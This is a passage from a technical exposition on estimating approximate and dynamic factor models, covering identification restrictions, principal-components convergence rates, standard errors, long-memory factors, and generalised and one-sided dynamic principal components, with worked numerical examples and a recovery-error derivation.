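The freedom to rotate also complicates inference. Barigozzi shows that principal components estimate the loadings and factors only up to a random matrix Ĥ, which depends on the unknown true values. Without further restrictions, one cannot compute a valid confidence interval for a loading, even with a single factor, because its scale is unknown. Restrictions on the true factors and loadings make Ĥ approach the identity matrix once the signs are fixed, so the estimates are consistent. Whether the usual standard errors are valid depends on how fast Ĥ converges.

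| Restriction on the factors | Restriction on Λ′Λ/n | Size of the gap between Ĥ and the identity | Usual standard errors for loadings | Usual standard errors for factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population covariance matrix is the identity | Diagonal for every n | Larger of 1/n and 1/√T | Not valid | Valid if n/T → 0 |
| Population covariance matrix is the identity | Diagonal in the limit | Larger of 1/√n and 1/√T | Not valid | Not valid |
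| Sample covariance matrix is exactly the identity | Diagonal for every n | Larger of 1/n and 1/T | Valid | Valid |

(The last row also needs n and T not to grow at very different speeds.)

Suppose that a model has one factor, whose values are independent normal draws with a true variance of 1, and that T = 480. The factor's sample variance will typically differ from 1 by about 6.5%. The estimator scales its factor to have a sample variance of exactly 1, which introduces an error of about 3% into every loading. The usual standard error for a loading of 1, with noise of variance 1, is about 4.6%. Both errors shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, so the scaling error never becomes negligible relative to the other. The correct standard error includes both and is about 22% larger than the usual one. The common component is unaffected, because the scaling errors in the factor and the loading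 cancel when the two are multiplied.

Requiring the sample covariance matrix to be exactly the identity removes the discrepancy by assumption. But Barigozzi points out that random factors satisfy that requirement with probability zero, so the resulting standard errors make sense only if one treats the factors as fixed numbers or conditions on the path they took. Under the restrictions he considers most realistic, in the second row of the table, neither set of standard errors is valid. Some tests remain valid, and he shows how to test whether a series has zero loadings on all the factors, since such loadings are zero in every rotation.

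The choice of restrictions also affects maximum likelihood estimation. Bai and Li consider five sets of restrictions and find that the distributions of the estimates depend on which set the analyst imposes. Bai and Ng (2013), in *Principal components estimation and identification of static factors*, work out what the choice implies for regressions that use estimated factors as predictors. The choice matters little when the goal is only to forecast.

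### The condition BB′/n → I

For a single dynamic factor with k lags, the loadings form a (k + 1) × n matrix B, with one row for each of fₜ, fₜ₋₁, …, fₜ₋ₖ and one column for each series. The diagonal entries of BB′/n are the average squared loadings on the factor and on each of its lags. The other entries are average products, such as the average of b₀ᵢb₁ᵢ. The condition BB′/n → I requires the average squares to approach 1 and the average products to approach 0 as n grows. Both Smucler and Peña et al. call this a standardisation assumption.

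The condition on BB′/n sets the factor's scale. Doubling the factor and halving all its loadings leaves the common component unchanged but divides BB′/n by four, so only one of the two versions can satisfy the condition. Under this condition, the average variance of the common components approaches (k + 1) times the variance of fₜ. If the data have also been rescaled to variance one, the factor's variance can be at most 1/(k + 1) in the limit, so an analyst can't also set it to 1.

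The condition also makes the factor and its lags pervasive. Write Γ for the covariance matrix of fₜ, fₜ₋₁, …, fₜ₋ₖ. The covariance matrix of the common components is B′ΓB, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the much smaller matrix Γ^½ BB′ Γ^½. Dividing by n and letting n grow turns this into Γ. For large n, then, each common eigenvalue is approximately n times an eigenvalue of Γ. All k + 1 of them grow in proportion to n, provided that Γ has no zero eigenvalue, which means that no exact linear relation connects the factor and its lags. (A perfect sine wave breaks this proviso when k is 2 or more, since each value is a fixed combination of the previous two.)

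If the factor and its lag are nearly collinear, the smaller common eigenvalue still grows with the number of series, but more slowly. With one lag, factor variance 1 and correlation a between successive factor values, the eigenvalues of Γ are 1 + a and 1 − a. For 100 series, the common eigenvalues are about 190 and 10 if a = 0.9, and about 199 and 1 if a = 0.99. An eigenvalue of 1 is no larger than those of noise with variance 1.

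So the condition BB′/n → I is much stronger than the eigenvalue condition for a unique split. Lag loadings of 1/√i satisfied the eigenvalue condition in the previous section, but BB′/n → I excludes them because their average square goes to zero. Pervasiveness alone does not require the limit to be the identity. The same argument works if BB′/n approaches any positive definite matrix, as Bai and Ng assume for their static factors.

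If static factors can be rotated freely, assuming that Λ′Λ/n tends to the identity is no more restrictive than assuming that it tends to a positive definite matrix Σ. Setting K = Σ^(−½) gives new loadings ΛK for which the limit is the identity. Stock and Watson use the identity in this way, and state that their assumption both identifies the factors and guarantees that each contributes to the average variance of the series.

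Successive lags of one factor do not allow this. A rotation replaces fₜ and fₜ₋₁ by two mixtures, say

pfₜ + qfₜ₋₁ and sfₜ + ufₜ₋₁.

The second mixture is the first one lagged only if it equals pfₜ₋₁ + qfₜ₋₂, which requires q = s = 0 and u = p. So the only change that preserves the lag structure is multiplying the factor by a constant. With one lag, the condition BB′/n → I imposes three restrictions, two on average squares and one on an average product. Rescaling the factor can satisfy one of them, but the other two are assumptions about the data. With k lags there are (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 − 1 such assumptions, or five for two lags.

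The standardisation conditions can rule out fₜ and fₜ₋₁ as the static factors even when both are pervasive. Consider a panel that repeats the four series of the earlier table over and over. The average squared loadings are 0.4725 on fₜ and 0.305 on fₜ₋₁, and the average product is −0.0175. If fₜ is white noise with variance 1, the common eigenvalues are about 0.47n and 0.30n, so both static factors are pervasive. But rescaling the factor to bring the first average to 1 brings the second only to 0.65. A rotation can turn the matrix of these averages into the identity, but the new factors are proportional to 0.995fₜ − 0.103fₜ₋₁ and 0.103fₜ + 0.995fₜ₋₁, and the second is not the lag of the first.

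Bai and Wang (2012) show in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models* that, with q dynamic factors and k lags, the static form needs q²(k + 1)² restrictions to fix the rotation, while a model that keeps the lag structure needs only q². One of their schemes gives the surprises in the factors an identity covariance matrix and makes the matrix of the first q series' loadings on the current factors lower triangular, with positive diagonal entries. For a single factor, this sets the variance of its surprises to one and makes the first series' current loading positive, but does not restrict the loadings on lags.

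The identity may well be stronger than the theory needs. Smucler's consistency proof uses it only to bound the overall size of the loadings. His simulations can't show whether it matters, because he orthogonalised the simulated loadings so that BB′/n equals the identity exactly. Peña and colleagues simulated loadings that depart from it. In one design, the loadings of series i on the factor and its three lags are proportional to sin(2πi/n), cos(2πi/n), i/n and 1. Their average squares approach 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1, and the average product of the last two approaches 1/2, so no rescaling of the factor satisfies the condition. ODPC had the lowest average forecast error of the four methods in that design at every panel size they tried. This is some evidence that ODPC tolerates loadings outside the condition, although it concerns forecast error and not recovery of the common component.

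## How do principal components recover the common part, and how fast does the error fall?

Principal components estimation applies the eigenvalue argument for a unique split to actual data, so the forecaster has to estimate the covariance matrix, which adds a second source of error. A limited number of series leaves noise in the estimated factors, and a limited number of periods leaves noise in the estimated loadings. Both errors carry over to the estimated common component. The results below assume that the forecaster knows r, the number of static factors.

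### From the data to the common component

Put the data in a matrix X with T rows, one for each period, and n columns, one for each series. The estimator is the set of r factors and loadings with the smallest fit error. Computing it takes five steps:

1. Subtract from each series its sample mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Compute the n × n sample covariance matrix, X′X/T.
3. Find its r largest eigenvalues and the corresponding eigenvectors, scaled to unit length.
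4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue to get the loadings. For the value of a factor at date t, weight the n series at that date by the entries of the eigenvector, add up, and divide by the square root of the eigenvalue.
5. For each series, multiply the loadings by the factors and add up. This gives the estimated common component in standardised units, and reversing step 1 restores the original ones.

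Barigozzi shows why eigenvectors solve the problem by eliminating the factors from it. For any given loadings, the best factors at each date come from a least-squares regression of that date's n observations on the loadings. Substituting these factors back into the problem reduces it to choosing the r directions that capture the most variance in the panel, which are the leading eigenvectors.

Suppose three series have the leading eigenvector (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), with eigenvalue 2.25, and their values today are 3, 0 and 3. The loadings are 1.5 times the eigenvector, or 1, 1 and 0.5. The sum of today's values, weighted by the eigenvector, is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the factor is 3/1.5 = 2 and the estimated common components are 2, 2 and 1. Series 2 gets a common component of 2 although its value is 0, because the other two series are high.

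The 1.5 cancels between the factor and the loadings. In general, if V̂ is the n × r matrix of eigenvectors, the estimated common component at date t is V̂V̂′xₜ. The eigenvectors are estimated from the whole sample, but once they are known, the formula uses only the data for date t. A forecaster can therefore apply it to the latest observation, unlike methods that average over future values.

Principal components can also be computed from the T × T matrix XX′/n, whose entry for two periods is the average across series of the product of each series' values in those periods. Its leading eigenvectors, multiplied by √T, are the estimated factors, and regressing each series on them gives the loadings. X′X and XX′ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and the two methods give identical answers. *Inferential Theory for Factor Models of Large Dimensions* (Bai, 2003) used the T × T form. With 400 series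 and 100 periods, this form requires the eigenvectors of a 100 × 100 matrix instead of a 400 × 400 one.

### Why the estimate converges

The proof in Barigozzi shows how an error in the covariance matrix affects the eigenvectors. It measures the distance between two matrices by the most that their difference can stretch a vector of length one.

The first step bounds the sampling error. After division by n, the sample covariance matrix lies within a distance of order 1/√T of the population covariance matrix, however many series there are. This requires finite fourth moments and dependence over time that dies out fast enough for sample averages to converge. The common and idiosyncratic components must also be uncorrelated in the same period, but they don't have to be independent.

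The defining assumption of an approximate factor model is that the idiosyncratic eigenvalues are bounded, so the noise adds only a term of order 1/n once the covariance matrix is divided by n. With both matrices divided by n, the sample covariance matrix differs from the covariance matrix of the common component by at most order 1/n + 1/√T.

Weyl's inequality then extends the result to the eigenvalues. If two symmetric matrices are a distance δ apart, their kth largest eigenvalues differ by at most δ for every k. Since the r common eigenvalues stay positive after division by n, r sample eigenvalues are clearly larger than the rest in a large enough panel.

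The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the error in the eigenvectors by a constant times δ divided by the gap between the relevant eigenvalues. Pervasiveness keeps the r-th eigenvalue away from zero, so the r estimated eigenvectors span nearly the right space, which is all that recovering the common component requires. Matching the eigenvectors one by one also requires gaps among the r eigenvalues, which is why Barigozzi assumes that they are distinct.

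The gap can be small in practice. In the previous section's example of a factor and its lag with a correlation of 0.9, the common eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 after division by n. A matrix error of 0.05 is small relative to 1.9 but half of 0.1, so the bound is weak for the second direction until the panel is much larger.

The true loadings span the same space as the eigenvectors of the common component's covariance matrix. The estimated loadings therefore converge to the true ones up to a rotation, which does not affect the common component.

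A shorter argument, which Barigozzi also gives, avoids eigenvectors altogether. No matrix of rank r is closer to the data than the principal components reconstruction. The true common component also has rank r, and its distance from the data is the size of the noise matrix, ‖E‖. The reconstruction is at least as close to the data, so it lies within 2‖E‖ of the truth. Independent noise with variance s² has ‖E‖ close to s(√n + √T) in a large panel. The difference between the reconstruction and the truth has rank at most 2r, so the recovery error is at most about

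8rs²(1/√n + 1/√T)².

This bound goes to zero as n and T grow, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. With two factors, noise variance 1 and n = T = 100, the bound is 0.64, while the formula derived below gives 0.04.

### What each rate measures

Published convergence rates for the same estimator differ, partly because they measure different things. The table lists the rates, without constants, for factors and loadings after the appropriate rotation.

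| Estimate | Order of the error | n = 400, T = 100 | n = 1,600, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of one series | Larger of 1/n and 1/√T | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Factors at one date | Larger of 1/√n and 1/T | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Common component of one series at one date | Larger of 1/√n and 1/√T | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recovery error, an average of squares | Larger of 1/n and 1/T | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows describe the same accuracy, because the average squared error is of order 1/min(n, T), the square of the rate Bai derived for a single value, 1/min(√n, √T). Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, first established the 1/min(n, T) rate for the average squared error of the factors, without restricting how n and T grow relative to each other. In their simpler proofs of 2020, they derive the rate for the common component from the rates for the factors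 and loadings.

The estimated factors can converge faster than the estimated common component. A forecaster estimates today's factors by averaging over n series, so a short sample adds relatively little error if the means of the series are known. Estimating the means adds the error of order 1/√T described in the previous section. To estimate the common component, the forecaster also needs the loadings, which must be estimated from only T observations per series. Going from 400 to 1,600 series therefore halves the order of the error in the factors without changing that of the common component.

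The faster rates for individual factors and loadings require stronger assumptions. The eigenvector argument above gives only the larger of 1/√n and 1/√T for the factors at one date. To improve on this, Barigozzi assumes that the factors and the noise are independent, which restricts how their products behave as well as their correlations. He notes that none of these rates covers the largest error anywhere in the panel. Bounding that error requires further conditions, such as distributions with exponentially decaying tails.

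All these results are for joint limits, in which n and T grow together. An older approach took one dimension to infinity first and then the other, which can be misleading. For example, the ratio n/(n + T) tends to 1 if n goes to infinity first and to 0 if T does, so neither limit is reliable for a panel with n = T, where the ratio is one half. Bai notes that a joint limit implies the corresponding sequential limits, but not the reverse.

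Some joint limits require conditions on the relative sizes of n and T. The usual normal approximations hold for the loadings only if √T/n goes to zero, and for the factors only if √n/T does. With 100 series and 480 months, these ratios are 0.22 and 0.02. The common component needs neither condition because the error left over in its approximation is of order 1/min(n, T), which is always small compared with 1/min(√n, √T).

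### The uncertainty of a single value

An average error says little about how far to trust the estimate for one series today. Bai showed that the error in a single common value is approximately normal in large panels, with a variance that has one part for each dimension of the panel. In the notation of the previous section, with λᵢ for the loadings of series i, Σ for the limit of Λ′Λ/n and Q for the covariance matrix of the factors, it is

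(1/n) λᵢ′Σ⁻¹WₜΣ⁻¹λᵢ + (1/T) Fₜ′Q⁻¹ZᵢQ⁻¹Fₜ.

Wₜ is the variance of the noise at date t after weighting each series by its loadings, adding up and dividing by √n. Zᵢ is the variance of the products of the factors and the noise in series i, added up over time and divided by √T. For simplicity, suppose that the noise is independent across series and over time, with variance s². Then Wₜ = s²Σ and Zᵢ = s²Q, and with a single factor the formula reduces to

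s² [λᵢ²/(nΣ) + Fₜ²/(TQ)].

The 1/n term comes from estimating today's factor. If the loadings were known, the forecaster would regress today's n observations on them, and the noise in those observations would produce an error in the factor with variance s²/(nΣ). The estimate of series i's common component multiplies this error by the series' loading, so doubling the loading quadruples the resulting variance.

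The 1/T term comes from estimating the loading. If the factor were known, regressing series i on it would give a slope with error variance s²/(TQ). The forecaster multiplies this slope by today's factor, so an error in the slope has little effect when the factor is near its mean and a large effect when the factor is far from it.

With 100 series, 480 months, unit loadings, and a factor and noise that each have variance 1, the estimated common component has an error variance of 0.010 and a standard error of 0.10 when the factor is zero. In a deep recession, with the factor three standard deviations below its mean, the error variance rises to 0.010 + 9/480 = 0.029 and the standard error to 0.17. The estimate is therefore less precise in deep recessions, which is likely when forecasters most want it.

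Bai and Ng confirm that this variance does not depend on the rotation, so a forecaster can compute a confidence interval for the common component without extra restrictions. The interval covers only the common component, and an interval for a forecast of the series must also allow for future noise.

### A formula for the recovery error

Averaging the variance over the whole panel gives a simple approximation to the recovery error. With r factors, λᵢ′Σ⁻¹λᵢ averages r across series and Fₜ′Q⁻¹Fₜ averages r across periods, whatever the loadings and factors are. For independent noise the average variance is therefore

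rs²(1/n + 1/T).

Onatski (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Squared Estimation Error in Misspecified Factor Models*, obtained the same expression for strong factors when n and T grow in proportion. He considered two spaces, one made up of all combinations of the true factors' paths over time and the other of all combinations of the true loadings across series. The recovery error is approximately the average squared value of the part of the noise that falls in at least one of them. Only noise that resembles a factor's path over time, or its pattern across series, ends up in the estimated common component.

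A count of parameters supplies a small correction. A rank-r matrix with n columns and T rows has r(n + T − r) free parameters. Loadings and factors contribute rn + rT, and subtracting r² allows for rotations. Least squares typically absorbs noise of variance s² for each parameter it fits. Dividing by the nT observations gives

recovery error ≈ rs²(n + T − r)/(nT).

The correction, r²s²/(nT), avoids counting twice the noise that lies in both of Onatski's spaces. It is tiny unless n or T is small. The formula gives the following values when r = 2 and s² = 1.

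| n | T | Recovery error | Error if the factors were observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Without limit | 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

With T = 100, increasing the panel from 100 to 400 series reduces the error by 37%. Adding more series can reduce the remaining error by at most 20%, to the floor of rs²/T = 0.02. Onatski also shows that this floor equals the error for a statistician who observes the factors and estimates only the loadings. So with independent noise, enough series can eliminate the error from not observing the factors, but only more periods can reduce the error from estimating the loadings.

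The formula is symmetric, so 400 periods and 100 series give the same 0.025. If the number of periods grew without limit while the number of series stayed at 100, the error would fall only to 0.02, because averaging over 100 series leaves some noise in the factors at every date.

The noise that enters the reconstruction also makes the fit look too good. By the identity relating fit error to recovery error, the fit error is approximately s² minus the recovery error, or 0.96 instead of 1 for n = T = 100. A forecaster who estimates the noise variance from the residuals will therefore underestimate it slightly unless they correct for the number of parameters.

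These figures assume that the factors' eigenvalues are well above those of the noise. If a factor's eigenvalue is closer to the noise eigenvalues, errors in its estimated direction add to the total error, and whether adding more series helps becomes a separate question. The formula also describes static principal components, so it may not match simulated errors for methods that reconstruct the panel from one component and its lags.

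### When the noise is correlated

Weak correlation in the noise changes the constants but not the rates. Correlation across series affects the error through Wₜ. In the earlier example of noise correlated in pairs, it raises the 1/n term by half.

Autocorrelation in the noise affects the error through Zᵢ, and the size of the effect also depends on the factors. When the noise is independent of the factors, Zᵢ is the sum of the products of their autocovariances over all leads and lags. If a factor keeps 90% of its value from month to month and the noise keeps 50%, the product is multiplied by 0.45 with each additional lag. If both have variance 1, the sum is 1.45/0.55 ≈ 2.6, so the 1/T term is 2.6 times as large as with uncorrelated noise. In the recession example, this raises the standard error from 0.17 to 0.24. If the factor were uncorrelated over time, autocorrelation in the noise would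 not change this term.

Serial correlation in the noise can also distort the estimated factors. As n grows with T fixed, averaging across series makes the T × T matrix XX′/n approach the factors' contribution plus the average autocovariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is uncorrelated over time and has the same average variance in every period, it adds a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises all the eigenvalues equally and does not change the eigenvectors. Otherwise, the noise can change the eigenvectors, and adding series does not correct this. Bai proved that, with T fixed, the estimated factors are consistent if and only if the noise meets both conditions.

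The distortion shrinks as T grows because the factors' eigenvalues in XX′/n grow with T, while those of weakly autocorrelated noise stay bounded. Bai and Ng show that serial correlation adds at most a term of order 1/T to the relevant squared error, so the overall rate is still 1/min(n, T). But the exact floor of rs²/T in the table depends on the noise being independent.

### Factors with long memory

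The theory so far is for stationary data, and forecasters usually difference trending series before computing principal components. *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (Ammon, Hartl and Tschernig, 2026) covers the case where the data are left in levels and the factors are highly persistent.

The memory parameter d measures how persistent a factor is. With d = 0 the effect of a shock dies out quickly, and with d = 1 it is permanent, as in a random walk. For values in between, the effect fades slowly; in the simplest version of the model with d = 0.75, about a quarter of a shock remains after 100 periods. A factor is stationary if d is below 0.5 and nonstationary if d is above 0.5.

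A nonstationary factor wanders further from its starting point as the sample lengthens, so its eigenvalue grows with T as well as n. The eigenvalue is of order nT²ᵈ⁻¹, which is n√T for d = 0.75 and nT for d = 1. Stationary factors have eigenvalues of order n, and the noise eigenvalues stay bounded. Persistence therefore makes a common factor easier to distinguish from the noise.

Ammon and colleagues prove that principal components in levels recover all the factors, up to rotation, with an average squared error of order 1/n. Their theorem requires T to grow faster than n, and in that case the rate is the same as for stationary factors.

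The result changes if the forecaster tries to isolate the nonstationary factors. The estimates of these factors then contain a little of the stationary ones. This error need not vanish, but it becomes small relative to the nonstationary factors, which keep growing. The root-mean-square relative error is of order T^(½−d), where d is the smallest memory parameter among the nonstationary factors. Quadrupling the sample length T halves T^(½−d) when d = 1 but reduces it by only 29% when d = 0.75.

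When separating one group of nonstationary factors from the next, the relative error is of order T raised to minus the difference between their memory parameters. With 480 months, this rate gives 0.05 for memory parameters of 1.25 and 0.75, but 0.54 for 1.0 and 0.9. This error matters to an analyst who wants to label one factor "trend" and another "cycle", but a forecaster who needs only the complete common component can use all the factors together.

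Differencing gives up the extra signal. Ammon and colleagues simulated three factors with memory parameters of 1.25, 0.75 and 0, and found the largest noise standard deviation at which a standard criterion still picked the right number of factors in at least half of 1,000 trials. For n = T = 100, this threshold was 1.24 in levels and 0.77 after first differencing. They then shrank the shocks to the nonstationary factors so that the factors' average squares stayed bounded as T grew. With n = T = 1,000, the thresholds were 0.91 in levels and 0.014 in differences, so after differencing the criterion worked only when there was very little noise.

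These experiments measure detection, not recovery error, and their design favours levels over differences. The simulated noise was uncorrelated over time, so differencing doubles its variance. If the noise is close to a random walk, differencing removes most of its persistence and could work better than using levels.

The same authors estimated common warming from monthly temperatures at 308 European weather stations between 1960 and 2025, after filtering out movements shorter than about a year. With the data in levels, the criterion selected two factors, and the common component implied that 2021–2025 was 2.15°C warmer on average than 1960–1990. After differencing, it selected one factor and the estimate was 2.02°C. The differenced model also assigned less of the warming to southwestern and central Europe and more to the north. Nobody observes the true common component, so the exercise can't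 show which version recovers it better.

Long memory helps only when it is in the factors. The theorem assumes that the noise is stationary and has short memory, because the noise's sample covariances must be close to their population values. Two unrelated random walks can have a large sample covariance however long the sample is, and such movements may appear as factors in the principal components. If the idiosyncratic parts of the series have trends of their own, as they may in a panel of price levels or output, the forecaster still has to difference the data first.

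## What does a reconstruction from one component and its lags recover?

Static principal components treat a factor and its k lags as k + 1 separate series. With one lag and 480 months, the analyst estimates 960 factor values, although 481 would be enough, because this month's lag is last month's factor. With dynamic principal components, the analyst avoids this duplication by rebuilding the whole panel from a single series and its own lags, choosing the series that gives the smallest fit error. Because the method is defined only by fit error, showing that it recovers the common component requires a proof.

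### Generalised dynamic principal components

A reconstruction from one series f and k of its lags has the form

x̂ᵢₜ = aᵢ + b₀ᵢ fₜ + b₁ᵢ fₜ₋₁ + … + bₖᵢ fₜ₋ₖ.

In *Generalized Dynamic Principal Components*, Peña and Yohai (2016) choose the series f, loadings b and intercepts a that minimise the fit error. This f is the first generalised dynamic principal component (GDPC). It has T + k values because reconstructing the first period requires k earlier ones. Peña and Yohai fix its mean at zero and its variance at one, since the intercepts and loadings could offset any other choice. When k = 0, it is the ordinary first principal component. The second GDPC is the first GDPC of the residuals.

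David Brillinger had earlier built dynamic principal components as weighted sums of past, present and future data. Peña and Yohai drop that restriction and treat every value of f as a free parameter, to let the component adapt to nonstationary series. Their approach also works with loss functions that limit the influence of outliers.

The computation starts from the ordinary first principal component as f and alternates between two least-squares steps. The first regresses each series on f and its lags to get the loadings. The second holds the loadings fixed and finds the best f by solving a system of T + k linear equations. The number of equations does not depend on n, so the method can handle thousands of series.

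The step that updates f shows which data matter. Suppose that k = 1, that the average squared loadings on fₜ and fₜ₋₁ are both 1, and that the average product of the two loadings is 0. Away from the ends of the sample, the solution is

f̂ₜ = ½ (average of b₀ᵢ xᵢₜ) + ½ (average of b₁ᵢ xᵢ,ₜ₊₁).

March's factor affects the early series in March and the late ones in April, and GDPC averages the two signals. If the noise is independent with variance s², the estimated factor has an error variance of s²/(2n). The last month in the sample has no following month to use, so its error variance is s²/n. With other loadings, the weights can extend to more distant months in both directions. Peña and Yohai show that the weights decline geometrically for stationary data and one lag.

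The factor estimate loses more accuracy at the end of the sample when few series react to the factor immediately. With 100 series, noise variance 1, and average squared loadings of 0.1 on fₜ and 1 on fₜ₋₁, the estimate's error variance is 0.009 in the middle of the sample and 0.1 in the last month. In *gdpc*, a guide to their software, Peña, Smucler and Yohai attribute the noisy ends of the component to the use of leads as well as lags, and conclude that GDPC is not directly useful for forecasting.

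GDPC reconstructs data well. Peña and Yohai simulated panels in which a white-noise factor fₜ and its two lags contributed an average variance of about 133 per series and the noise contributed 1. Averaged over 1,000 replications, the fit error was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every panel size. The lowest value came from the smallest panel, with 20 series and 100 periods, where 180 free parameters fit 2,000 observations and should absorb about 9% of the noise. The ordinary first principal component with two lags left a fit error of 52 to 59, because that component mixes fₜ with its lags and two lags of the mixture are not enough to separate them.

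However, a close fit is no evidence that a common component exists. In another of their experiments, the panel is a rotation of n independent nonstationary processes, so no fixed number of factors drives it as n grows. Yet one GDPC with ten lags explained 86% of the variance of 200 such series over 400 periods. Overfitting in the usual sense cannot account for this, because the number of free parameters was only 3.5% of the number of observations. As with the random walks in the previous section, unrelated series can appear to share a factor. This does no harm in data compression, one intended use of GDPC, but a forecaster would be wrong to treat the 86% as a common component.

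### One-sided components

ODPC, the one-sided method of Peña and colleagues, restricts the component to the form

fₜ = sum over series i and lags h = 0, …, k₁ of wₕᵢ xᵢ,ₜ₋ₕ,

where the squared weights add up to one. The analyst then reconstructs the panel from fₜ and k₂ of its lags, again minimising the fit error. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the ordinary first principal component as f.
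2. Regress each series on a constant, fₜ and its k₂ lags. This gives the intercepts and loadings.
3. Hold the loadings fixed. The reconstruction is now linear in the weights w, so one large regression gives the best weights. Rescale them to unit length.
4. Compute the new f from the weights and return to step 2, until the proportional fall in the fit error is below a chosen tolerance.

The regression in step 3 is the slow part. With 100 series, 480 months and one lag in each place, it has 200 unknown weights and 47,800 equations. Peña and colleagues found that, for panels with many series, improving the weights a little in each round was faster than solving for them completely. According to its documentation, the R package *odpc* uses full least squares by default only for fewer than ten series, and takes one gradient step per round for larger panels.

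No round of full least squares can raise the fit error, but the algorithm may settle at a local minimum. Peña and colleagues warn that the starting value must be close enough to the optimum. For example, suppose the factor is white noise with variance 1, the average squared loadings are 0.5 on fₜ and 1 on fₜ₋₁, and the average product of the two loadings is 0. In a large panel, the first ordinary principal component is then fₜ₋₁, because it has the larger eigenvalue. If the algorithm starts there, step 2 finds the correct loadings on fₜ₋₁ and loadings of zero on its lag, fₜ₋₂. Step 3 returns the same component, so the algorithm stops, and the reconstruction misses the third of the common variance that comes from fₜ. This is a true local minimum, because mixing a little of fₜ into the component makes the fit worse.

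Peña and colleagues mention the first GDPC as an alternative starting value, which would help here because the GDPC software works internally with a component and its future values, so a start at fₜ₋₁ also makes fₜ available. For the same reason, the GDPC algorithm can get stuck when the larger loadings are on the current factor. An easy precaution with either method is to repeat the calculation with the starting series shifted by one or more periods and keep the solution with the lowest fit error.

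*Forecasting High Dimensional Time Series with Dynamic Dimension Reduction* (Peña and Yohai, 2025) generalises ODPC by choosing components to fit the panel h periods ahead. ODPC is the special case h = 0, which fits the current panel. When h is positive, even a perfect fit cannot recover the whole future common component, because part of it depends on shocks that have not happened yet. The target is then the predictable part, and the best weights can differ across horizons.

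### Why a close fit recovers the common component

Smucler proved that GDPC recovers the common component of a panel with one dynamic factor and k lags, if the analyst uses the right k. Write E for the T × n matrix of noise and D for the matrix of gaps between the reconstruction and the true common component. ⟨E, D⟩ is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, the most that E can stretch a vector of length one. The proof has five steps:

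1. The true factor, with its true loadings, is one of the candidates over which GDPC minimises.
2. By the identity that links fit error to recovery error, the recovery error is therefore at most 2⟨E, D⟩/(nT).
3. D has low rank. The common component has rank at most k + 1, and the reconstruction adds at most k + 1 more plus one for the intercepts. D is therefore a sum of at most 2k + 3 patterns, each of which is a path over time multiplied by a profile across series. If the path and the profile have unit length, the sum of products of the noise with the pattern is at most ‖E‖. It follows that ⟨E, D⟩ is at most rank(D) × ‖E‖ × ‖D‖.
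4. ‖D‖ is at most of order √(nT). The reconstruction comes from a least-squares projection of the data, so it cannot be larger than the data, and the assumptions on the factor and loadings keep the data to that order.
5. ‖E‖/√(nT) is at most of the order of the larger of 1/T^¼ and 1/n^¼.

Multiplying the pieces together gives a recovery error of order 1/min(T^¼, n^¼).

Step 5 requires the noise to be only weakly dependent. Smucler shows that the square of ‖E‖²/(nT) is at most the average, over all n² pairs of series, of the squared sample covariance of their noise. For independent noise with variance 1, the n pairs that match a series with itself contribute about 1/n, and the other pairs contribute about 1/T. Taking the fourth root gives the rate in step 5. In the general case, a bound on the average autocovariances of the noise gives the 1/T part, and a bound on the covariances between products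 of noise terms gives the 1/n part. The theorem lets n and T grow together, with no restriction on how fast n grows relative to T.

### A faster rate from the same argument

The fourth step bounds D loosely, by the size of the data, even though D is the error that the proof shows to be small. Keeping D on both sides of the inequality gives a better rate. The following derivation is not in Smucler's paper.

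Write ‖D‖²_F for the sum of the squared entries of D, which is nT times the recovery error. The first two steps of the proof say that

‖D‖²_F ≤ 2⟨E, D⟩.

⟨E, D⟩ is at most ‖E‖ times the sum of the singular values of D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √rank(D) × ‖D‖_F. Therefore

‖D‖²_F ≤ 2 √rank(D) ‖E‖ ‖D‖_F,

and dividing by ‖D‖_F and squaring gives

‖D‖²_F ≤ 4 rank(D) ‖E‖².

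The recovery error divided by nT is at most a constant times ‖E‖²/(nT). Under Smucler's bound on the noise, this is of order 1/min(√T, √n). The rate improves further if ‖E‖² is of order T + n. This holds for independent noise with equal variances and finite fourth moments, and for noise that mixes such independent shocks across series and over time through matrices with bounded norms.

| Argument | Order of the recovery error | Fall when n and T both double |
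|---|---|---|
| Smucler's theorem | 1/min(T^¼, n^¼) | 16% |
| Tighter inequality, Smucler's assumptions on the noise | 1/min(√T, √n) | 29% |
| Tighter inequality, ‖E‖² of order T + n | 1/min(T, n) | 50% |

In Smucler's simulations with independent noise, doubling both n and T from 100 to 200 reduced GDPC's error by 47% in one design and 54% in the other, which agrees with the last row. The bound's constant is much too large, as it is in the similar bound for principal components. With one lag, n = T = 100 and noise variance 1, the bound is about 0.8, while the simulated error was 0.04.

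The tighter inequality also needs fewer assumptions. Dropping step 4 removes the condition BB′/n → I, and the factor doesn't have to be stationary either. Smucler leaves nonstationary factor models for future work, but a trending factor does not weaken this bound as long as ‖E‖ stays small. A trend in the noise would weaken it, which is the problem in the experiment with 200 unrelated series.

Using too many lags does not break the argument, because the true factor remains a candidate with loadings of zero on the extra lags. The rank of D rises, and so does the bound. Stopping at a local minimum is more serious. If the computed fit error exceeds the average squared noise by δ, the same algebra gives

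recovery error ≤ 8 rank(D) ‖E‖²/(nT) + 2δ.

A small excess is harmless. In the example where the algorithm never finds fₜ, δ is about 0.5, and more data will not reduce it.

With two dynamic factors, the first step of the proof fails because one component and its lags cannot generally reproduce the common component. Choosing two components together to minimise the fit error would restore that step, but GDPC extracts the second component from the residuals of the first. For ordinary principal components, extracting them one at a time gives the same reconstruction as choosing both at once. Neither Smucler's theorem nor the argument above establishes this for dynamic components.

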